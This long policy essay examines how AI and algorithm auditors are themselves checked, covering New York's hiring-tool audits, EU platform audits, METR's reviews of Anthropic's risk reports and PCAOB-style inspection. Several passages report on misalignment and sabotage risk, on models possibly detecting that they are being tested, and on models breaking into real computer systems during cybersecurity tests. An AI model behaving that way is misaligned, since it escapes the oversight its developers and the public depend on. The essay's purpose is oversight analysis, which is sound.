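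For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports a similarly low count of 19 audits in the law's first six months.

Most of the other employers may not have broken any rule, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or is used to overrule a human's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters also read each application can decide that its tool falls outside the law. Outsiders can't tell such an employer from one that uses no tool or one that is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

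Nearly all the audits they did find reported ratios above 0.8. The tools might have been that fair, or the auditors might have been lenient. An employer that got a bad result could also have stopped using the tool, or decided that the law didn't apply, and published nothing. That would make the published audits look good even if every auditor was honest, much as shopping for credit ratings does.

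The standards for the audits are also loose. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer with too few records of its own can rely on data from other employers that use the same tool, so its audit may describe a quite different group of applicants. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability among the main problems they met. They work for an auditing firm that sells software for complying with the law, so they have an interest in better audits but also know the practical difficulties well.

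New York City did little to find out who was breaking Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, found one problem among 32 companies. The state comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In a review published in December 2025, the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate checks and poor handling of complaints, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. Complaints were unlikely to reveal much, because applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them. California's registry of AI auditors will also depend heavily on complaints.

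Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say the department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better auditors alone would have made little difference in New York. The city would probably learn more by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool and, if it claims an exemption, to explain why. Employers can now avoid an audit by saying nothing, but under this rule they would have to make a false statement to avoid one.

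### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act defines more clearly who needs an audit. It requires one at least once a year for online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning that they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audit must be independent, but each company chooses and pays its own auditor, so this is the client-pays model. In the first round, EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

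The Act has several rules to keep auditors independent. An auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the same firm may not audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. The firm also may not sell the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the year before or after it. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) quotes the standard the auditor is supposed to meet, a "reasonable level of assurance" that the platform complied with its duties. Financial auditors use this term when they have enough evidence to make a serious error unlikely, though not impossible.

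The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timetable, under the article of the Act reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The platform then has a month to report how it has carried out the recommendations or justify not doing so. The auditor's report and the platform's response both go to the Commission, which can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

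Negative opinions were common in the first round of reports, which the platforms published in late 2024, so the auditors clearly didn't approve everything their clients did. But a single breach makes the overall opinion negative, so the number of negative opinions is a poor measure of how strict the auditors were, and the conclusions on individual duties are more informative. A platform with 50 duties and a 95% chance of fulfilling each one, independently of the others, would have a 92% chance of failing at least one. An auditor could also seem strict by reporting a late document and still be lenient about a difficult question, such as whether an algorithm harms teenagers.

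*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines four of the first reports, including those on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and concentrates on the rules for algorithms, such as the one that lets users choose a feed that isn't based on a profile of their behaviour. The study criticises the auditors for using inconsistent methods and lacking technical depth, and recommends that they simulate users and observe how the algorithm responds. For example, an auditor could create two accounts with very different interests, switch off profiling on both and check whether the feeds still differed. An auditor that only read the platform's description of the feature could make the same mistake as TÜV Rheinland, which examined the design of PIP's breast implants but never tested one.

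Because auditors have a right of access, vague duties are a bigger problem for them than lack of access. A platform must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, such as harm to elections or children, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. An auditor can easily confirm that the platform wrote a risk assessment, but would need some standard to say that the assessment was wrong. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) suggests that the Commission's rules for auditors could specify how to assess the risks and which factors to consider. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) considers a more concrete method, in which auditors sample a platform's content and check whether it is legal.

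The effect of the client-pays model on the results is harder to judge. An audit partner who wants to keep a platform as a client has a reason to choose a cheap method and interpret vague duties in the platform's favor. The resulting audit would look just like one by a firm that didn't know how to test an algorithm.

### The terms on which evaluators see frontier models

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face hack, has no legal right to examine a developer's models, so it works on whatever terms each developer offers. METR says its partners have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and that these companies have given it access and tokens.

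Auditors sometimes get very limited access. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested it through the kind of connection that customers' software uses, with a little extra information from Anthropic. Among METR's 38 hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, so METR couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident. METR's access seems to fall short of what Brundage and colleagues expect even at AAL-1, their lowest level of assurance.

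METR saw more in a pilot exercise that it ran in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately act against them. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. According to a thread reposted in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, which could decide what non-public evidence METR was allowed to disclose but had no editorial control.

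A company could also withdraw from the pilot without METR disclosing that it had taken part, as URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) notes. This probably made recruiting companies easier. But readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined, disliked its private report and left, so the published findings could have the same bias as New York's hiring audits.

Anthropic went further in October 2026, a month after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised stronger outside assessment. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to Kanehiro Akinai in Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), six METR staff got company hardware, workspace and nearly the same use of internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic says evaluators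 should hold no equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally.

Preparing transcripts for outside reviewers can lead a company to find its own mistakes. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set the search had missed. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

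### METR's review of a single report

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times before it got this access. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were crude and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because it had better evidence from its own tests and from the months since the model's release.

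Anthropic planned to revise its report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences. If METR had published only the second review, readers wouldn't have known how weak the first version of the argument was. Congress could require IVOs to do the same, which would make it harder to hide a draft that a client disliked.

The next review, published on 20 October, concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's August risk report had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their judgement solely on the internal version of that report. METR had started this work before the new access terms, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or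 redacted any part of the review. The company redacted nothing and suggested minor changes, but METR didn't alter any of its conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do more harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

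They also weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how much their agreement is worth. Even honest reviewers can't give much reassurance if their methods are weak. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that before the review there was a 10% chance that the risk was high. A careful reviewer might call the risk low 95% of the time when it is low, but also 60% of the time when it is high, because the evidence looks much the same. A favourable review would then reduce the chance that the risk is high only from 10% to about 6.6%.

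Better access would help only partly. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered an earlier model, METR doubted whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because models may detect when they are being tested. Even a reviewer who sees every result can't rule out misalignment if the tests could miss it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its most thorough assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models could reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no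 payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

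When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

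Private material led METR to change its view of what Anthropic had told the public. In the public version of the August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

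The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. An estimate of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether a company is above or below a factor of two. The result of a compliance audit against such a threshold would depend largely on who had to prove what. The policy could avoid this by requiring the company to act whenever a factor of two was plausible.

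Outsiders can check little of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work, which is a real concern because the report was about how to make AI research faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

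METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion, but can't check without seeing that evidence. Reporters had little to work with beyond the headline figure. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and didn't mention that it applied only to well-specified tasks.

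*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Cotra, who took part in METR's Hugging Face investigation, doesn't think there are settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. If that is right, an evaluator's judgement is worth little without the evidence behind it. METR's deeper access to Anthropic made its conclusions better informed, but everyone else had to take more on trust. Giving a second evaluator the same private evidence would help without revealing anything to competitors.

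### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that the company could take away any authority METR has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

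METR couldn't have forced Anthropic to do anything, and its access depends on the company's goodwill. METR takes no fee, but losing access could hurt an evaluator as much as losing a client hurts a paid validator, so both face a similar temptation to be lenient.

METR's record gives mixed evidence on whether it has given in to this temptation. In May, October and November it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, as a friendly evaluator would have. But it also published a counting mistake, called a central report far from adequate and suggested that the company had crossed its own threshold, which a friendly evaluator would have had little reason to do. The main weaknesses in these reviews were limited access, limited methods and evidence that the public couldn't see, and moving METR's staff to another building wouldn't address any of them.

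### Who is available to do this work?

In 2022 Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini published the first broad survey of the people who audit algorithms, *Who Audits the Auditors?* They catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations doing work relevant to such audits, received 152 survey responses and interviewed ten leaders in the field. Auditors had no common definition of an audit, so a company's claim that its product had been audited was hard to verify. The survey's recommendations included mandatory audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings and formal evaluation of the auditors, possibly through accreditation. New York and the EU have since introduced mandatory audits, but most of the new laws don't require auditors to be evaluated.

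Few of the people who can calculate an impact ratio could also judge whether a model would help someone make a toxin, so a long list of auditors can overstate how many are able to assess frontier AI. In its October announcement, Anthropic named its evaluators as METR, the biological risk specialist SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It was also in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR has worked with at least five of the largest developers, so a mistake in its methods could affect assessments of most of the industry.

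The number of people needed may be manageable. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks for a single question. If an IVO had to answer three such questions about each of four developers twice a year, it would need about 660 person-weeks a year, or roughly fourteen people working full time. The real number would be higher, since an adequacy assessment also has to examine safeguards, and METR found its own access and methods insufficient for a confident answer. But people who know what to look for, and the tests they would use, are probably scarce, and a government can't create either quickly by issuing more licences.

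Unskilled testing can also do damage. One outside partner built all four cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

Governments could easily choose the wrong remedy if they treated all these problems as rubber-stamping. Independent payment, for instance, is a good remedy when a validator wants to please its client, but it wouldn't have made New York's employers publish audits.

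| Weakness | Clearest example | Remedy most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliance | Employers covered by Local Law 144 that published no audit | Compulsory declarations and active inspection |
| Vague standards | Platforms' duty to assess systemic risks | Specific duties and common test methods |
| Lack of access | METR's brief test of Claude Mythos 5 | A legal right to models, records and staff |
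| Weak methods | METR's doubt that it would detect a higher risk of misalignment | Research, and seeded tests of the methods |
| Hidden evidence | Redactions in METR's November assessment | A second evaluator with the same access |
| Rubber-stamping | No confirmed case among these audits | Back-checks, and payment that the client doesn't control |

The last row may be due more to a lack of checking than to honest auditors. The comptroller in New York rechecked the city's enforcement but did not recalculate the impact ratios from an auditor's data. Doing so would take little work, since the formula is simple and the records already exist. European officials could likewise have a second firm repeat a few tests of each platform's algorithms.

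## Who should check the validators, and by what methods?

A public oversight body with its own technical staff should check AI validators, mainly by repeating parts of their work without letting them predict which parts. Studies of American financial auditing suggest that inspections make auditors stricter. Senior staff at one of the largest audit firms wanted advance warning of inspections so much that they obtained it improperly. But inspectors can become lenient too, especially if politicians control their jobs and budgets, so an oversight body has to publish enough for outsiders to notice if it does.

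### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

The best-known body of this kind is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. It is a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a public company. The board inspects the firms and writes the auditing standards, which the profession used to write itself. It can also fine auditors or bar them from auditing public companies.

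The PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and inspects the others at least once every three years. According to its *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, the PCAOB inspected more than 200 firms in 2025 and reviewed parts of more than 880 audits.

PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) shows how inspectors check a financial auditor. They chose 64 of Deloitte's audits, 48 of them because of their risks and 12 at random. A special team picked the other four to study particular topics, such as audit work sent to offshore centres. The inspectors read only part of each file, usually the hardest part. In three audits, they decided that Deloitte hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In one, it had tested too small a sample of a client's revenue.

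When inspectors find that an audit was deficient, the client's accounts may still be correct. The inspectors see the auditor's file and whatever the client has published, but they have no direct access to the client's books or managers. They can therefore identify careless auditing more easily than accounts that were wrongly approved. An AI oversight body could go further by running a copy of the model that the validator approved.

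The random selections are too few to be very informative. None of Deloitte's 12 had a serious deficiency, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%.

Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). These figures probably overstate how common bad audits are, because inspectors mostly look at risky ones.

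The PCAOB publishes the deficiencies it finds in individual audits but identifies each client only by a letter and an industry. By law, it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. In September 2026, it released previously withheld criticisms from two old reports because the problems had not been fixed in time (PCAOB, 2026). Botic, a board member who used to direct the inspections, is sure that the threat of publicity makes firms improve, according to PCAOB's *Looking to the Future*.

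Formal sanctions are less common. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity Fall* counts 37 PCAOB enforcement actions in 2025, down from 51 in 2024. Penalties in cases over how an audit was conducted fell by half, to $17.6 million.

### Do inspections improve audits?

The PCAOB's effect on American auditors of public companies is hard to measure because it inspects all of them. It is also supposed to inspect foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, but some governments refused to let it. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared the foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't.

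Auditors open to inspection warned more often than other auditors that a client might go out of business, and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups showed no visible difference before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the better auditors simply happened to work in the more open countries. The effect appeared even in countries that already had their own audit regulator.

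Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that a foreign auditor's first inspection also improved its work for clients that weren't listed in the United States. The PCAOB couldn't inspect those audits, so the improvement wasn't limited to work that inspectors might check.

Defond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, relied on differences in what inspectors found. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to examine more closely how auditors audited clients' internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate. The study tracked what each audit firm did after a critical report, adjusting for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year.

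Audit firms with more deficiencies later told more clients that their controls were inadequate. In an earlier version of the paper, DeFond and Lennox (2015) put the chance of such an opinion at 2.0% for firms with low deficiency rates (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% for firms with high ones (the 90th). Some of the extra warnings were deserved, because they went to companies whose accounts contained serious errors, so the auditors were probably not just being harsher with everyone to protect themselves. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that the auditors did more work.

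DeFond and Lennox acknowledge that earlier research mostly found inspections had little effect on American audits, and that auditors often dismiss inspectors' findings as differences of professional judgement. They also cite research that found little sign of American clients leaving an auditor after a bad inspection report. An AI developer would have even less reason to leave a validator that officials had called too lenient, so publishing inspection results won't be enough without sanctions.

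The Gujarat trial assigned its package of reforms at random, but none of these researchers could do the same with inspections. Still, the three studies make different comparisons and find effects in the same direction, which is better evidence than exists for any method of overseeing AI validators.

### When auditors know what is coming

Large audit firms also inspect their own work, and their staff can often guess which audits the firm will inspect. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that teams put extra effort into those audits and returned to their normal effort after a good rating. After a bad rating, they worked harder on the same client in later years.

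From 2015 to 2017, according to an SEC order, senior members of KPMG's audit-quality department obtained secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, along with its criteria for choosing them. Those involved included former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired. KPMG altered past audit work after receiving the information. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) announced that the firm had agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and hire an independent consultant.

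The scandal is evidence that inspections matter to audit firms, since staff would hardly have taken such a risk if they didn't care about the results. An AI oversight body must guard against similar misconduct, because few people understand frontier models well and staff will probably move back and forth between the body and the validators it inspects.

### A regulator under pressure

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB. The Senate removed that provision, but the SEC replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Brattle found that the PCAOB imposed 98% of its 2025 penalties before its chair resigned on 22 July. In June 2026 the board proposed to drop a requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Corso 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Two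 months later, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn 2026) reported that the board planned to close its office for investors. The board hasn't abandoned enforcement, though, and in November it created five specialist enforcement units (Bramwell 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, doubts that the four largest audit firms improved as much as their latest inspection results suggest. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), Kramer calculates that the fall in their deficiency rate from 20% to 8% had a 1 in 14,000 chance of being random. If earlier trends had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year.

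Kramer suspects that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. Kramer admits that this is speculation. The firms may have improved, and the PCAOB warns against comparing years because it inspects a different mix of audits each time. The law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret, so outsiders can't check whether findings were removed.

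The board's members also disagree about what to inspect. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and use individual audits mainly to see whether the system works. The chairman argues that a small, non-statistical sample of audits gives an incomplete view of a firm, and cites Andersen, where people who knew the right accounting answer couldn't get it adopted. Botic would be reluctant to review fewer audits. Auditors have a reason to do an audit properly if they think inspectors may well review it, and some partners complain that this worry makes them do too much work.

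Botic's argument is stronger for AI validators. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly at some plants than at others, so a review of their procedures would have missed the problem. An oversight body should still ask who can overrule a validator's specialists, but it needs to examine finished assessments to learn whether anyone has overruled them.

### Accreditors that check one another

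Accreditation relies less on inspecting finished work. ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies such as Britain's UKAS, requires them to examine a certifier's procedures, visit its offices and watch its staff at work. They must look at some of the certifier's work at least every two years and fully reassess the certifier within five. If it falls short, they can suspend, narrow or withdraw its accreditation.

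The accreditors also evaluate each other. A team from other countries visits a national accreditor, reads its files and observes its assessors. If the team is satisfied, the other members of the arrangement recognise that accreditor's accreditations as equivalent to their own. A 2008 EU regulation makes this peer evaluation compulsory. It also allows each member state only one accreditor and bars accreditors from making a profit or competing with each other, so a certifier usually can't choose a more lenient one.

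Peer evaluation is a practical way to share the scarce expertise that AI oversight will need. But accreditors know that the colleagues they criticise may evaluate them next. Auditors will also be careful when they know an assessor is watching, as KPMG's staff were with the files they expected inspectors to read. Observation therefore shows their ability but not their usual practice. An accredited firm certified the Pakistani clothing factory a few weeks before the fatal fire there in 2012.

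### Joint assessments of notified bodies

European supervision of notified bodies had a different weakness. Each country approved and supervised its own notified bodies, but a medical device that passed in one country could be sold throughout the EU. Patients in a country with strict supervision therefore still depended on the most lenient authority elsewhere in the EU.

After the PIP breast implant scandal, a 2013 EU regulation introduced joint assessments. When a national authority evaluates a notified body for medical devices, officials from the European Commission and other member states now take part. They can object if the authority is too lenient with a local company. In the years that followed, some notified bodies lost their approval or had it narrowed.

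The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices kept joint assessments and added more routine checks. The national authority must visit each notified body at least once a year and can also make unannounced visits. It reviews a sample of the body's assessments of manufacturers' technical files but doesn't normally retest the devices. A joint team repeats the full evaluation every few years.

Under the stricter supervision of the 2017 rules, too few notified bodies qualified in time to handle all the devices that needed new certificates. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines, for some devices until the end of 2028. AI validators are even scarcer, so an oversight body that immediately set a high standard might leave developers with no validator to hire.

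The EU AI Act lets the Commission investigate a notified body whose competence is in doubt, but it doesn't require joint assessments. American states could use joint assessments if they began to accept each other's validators. For example, California officials could join Connecticut's evaluation of a validator that wanted to work in both states.

| | PCAOB | Accreditation | EU notified bodies for medical devices |
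|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | National regulator | National accreditor | National authority, with the Commission and other countries for full evaluations |
| Main method | Reading parts of audit files | Reviewing procedures and watching staff | Visits, file reviews and joint assessments |
| How often? | Every year for the largest firms, at least every three years for others | Some work every two years, everything within five | Every year, with a joint evaluation every few years |
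| Do the checkers repeat the original tests? | No | Not usually | Not usually |
| Who checks the checker? | SEC and Congress | Accreditors from other countries | The Commission and other national authorities |

None of these bodies routinely does what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, which was to measure the same thing again.

### Oversight boards for AI

*Outsider Oversight* recommended an audit oversight board for AI in 2022, citing the PCAOB as a precedent. The board could belong to a public agency or be a separate public-interest institution. It would monitor auditors and set the scope and standards of audits. It could also discipline auditors, make them rotate between clients and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. The paper also proposed a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, which would help officials decide what to audit.

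*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) focuses on who writes the rules for audits. It argues that today's many inconsistent standards do harm, because each one soon goes out of date and companies can use weak audits to look safe. It proposes a permanent board that would keep revising the standards with continuing input from the people AI affects. Aviation, nuclear power and accounting already have comparable bodies.

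The two proposals can be combined, as the PCAOB already does by both setting auditing standards and inspecting audits. Inspectors who see many assessments are the first to learn that a standard test misses a flaw. But a board may be slow to admit that a test it wrote is bad, so people who had no part in writing the tests should plant known flaws and measure how many the tests miss.

An oversight body also needs to see what the validator saw. Partnership on AI suggests that assurance providers' agreements should let overseers see client information. For AI, that information should include the model itself.

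### A programme of checks

The programme should start with random back-checks. An AI oversight body would have far fewer assessments to inspect than the PCAOB. If four developers each needed two assessments a year, it would have eight to inspect. Repeating one in five would leave most of them unchecked, so it would do better to repeat part of every assessment.

If a validator faked five of the 50 experiments in an assessment, officials who repeat ten at random have a 69% chance of picking at least one of the fakes. Over two such assessments, the chance is 90%. But they would miss a single faked experiment 80% of the time, so they should always repeat the experiments that the approval mainly depends on.

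The validator should hand over its complete records and a copy of the model on the day it reports, and the oversight body should choose which experiments to repeat only after that. This way, the list can't leak before the validator reports, and the validator can't improve its records after learning which ones officials want. Whoever repeats the experiments shouldn't be competing with the validator for clients. Government testers or university laboratories could do this work.

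A back-check establishes whether the report was accurate, but not whether the validator chose good tests or examined the version that customers use. To check those, the oversight body needs surprise repeat assessments, in which a different team tests the current version with its own methods. The FRONTIER Act would let officials order repeat assessments but wouldn't require any. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients reported cleaner conditions during inspection periods, and another in which unannounced visits to nursing homes gave better information about care. Announced visits may be better for examining how an organisation runs itself, because the right people and records are available.

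After every serious incident, the oversight body should examine the file of each validator that approved the system. The validator may have skipped a test or ignored its result, or the developer may have changed the model afterwards. Sometimes no existing test would have found the flaw, and then the standards should be improved but the validator shouldn't be punished. These reviews can't replace random checks, because they would miss false passes that haven't caused harm yet.

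Complaints can reveal problems that sampling misses. *Outsider Oversight* reports that complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections, though residents of poorer areas are less likely to complain about some problems. A complaints channel should let validators' staff and developers' engineers report that a validator's tests are too easy, even if the validator has broken no rule, and the law should protect those who do.

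The oversight body should publish, for each validator, how many systems it assessed, how many it approved and how often back-checks contradicted its findings. It can withhold details that would help an attacker. Replacing developers' names with letters, as the PCAOB does for audited companies, would not hide their identities because there are so few developers.

It also needs penalties milder than revoking a licence, because officials may hesitate to close one of only three validators, and the validators will know that. The table suggests a scale of penalties.

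| Finding | Sanction |
|---|---|
| Honest mistake in one experiment | Corrected report |
| Careless work, or the same mistake in several reports | Published criticism, a fine and twice as many back-checks for a year |
| Tests that can't detect a certain kind of flaw | No licence for that kind of risk until the validator passes a seeded test |
| Hiding a flaw or altering evidence | Loss of the licence, a large fine and a ban for the people responsible |

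### Following one false pass

Suppose the standard allows no more than 5% of expert attacks to get past a model's biological safeguards. A validator tries 200 attacks and six succeed, so it reports a 3% success rate and approves the model. But the developer had supplied a version with an extra filter that customers don't get, and the validator never checked that the version it tested matched the one customers use.

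A week later, the oversight body repeats the 200 attacks on the copy the validator handed over. Seven succeed, which closely matches the report. The back-check confirms that the validator's measurement was accurate, even though the validator tested the wrong system.

In June a second team runs a surprise test on the version customers are using, and 24 of its 200 attacks succeed. If the two versions were equally safe, a difference this large would occur only about once in 1,000 comparisons. Officials ask the developer which version was running where and discover the missing filter. They suspend the approval immediately and leave blame for later.

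The validator has 30 days to answer the draft findings, and replies that it trusted the developer. The oversight body publishes the draft, the reply and its final decision together, with dangerous details removed, so that readers can see whether it dropped any criticism. It judges the mistake to be careless, so the validator pays a fine, faces more back-checks and has to confirm within a month that it examined the right version for each of its other clients. If the validator's emails showed that it had known about the filter, it would lose its licence.

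The false pass lasted more than three months even though the programme worked. Without the surprise assessment, it might have lasted until an engineer complained or someone misused the model.

### Who checks the oversight body?

An oversight body can also become lenient, and so could any inspector placed above it. It is better to give several institutions with different interests enough evidence to challenge the oversight body.

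Publishing inspection reports is the least expensive safeguard. Kramer could question the PCAOB's latest results only because the PCAOB publishes a report on every inspection. Kramer couldn't find out whether anyone had removed findings from the drafts, so an AI oversight body should publish its drafts too.

Legislatures have their own auditors. The New York state comptroller's staff found many possible violations of New York City's AI hiring law that the city had missed. The same method would work on an oversight body. The Government Accountability Office could have outside experts re-examine 20 closed cases, then report to Congress how many false passes officials had missed.

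Courts are better at correcting officials who are too strict with validators than officials who are too lenient. A validator that loses its licence has a strong reason to sue, and a judge can make officials justify their decision. When officials wrongly let a validator keep its licence, usually nobody with a right to sue knows about it. Victims could sue the validator after a disaster, as Elisabeth Schmitt sued TÜV Rheinland, but the FRONTIER Act would block almost all such cases.

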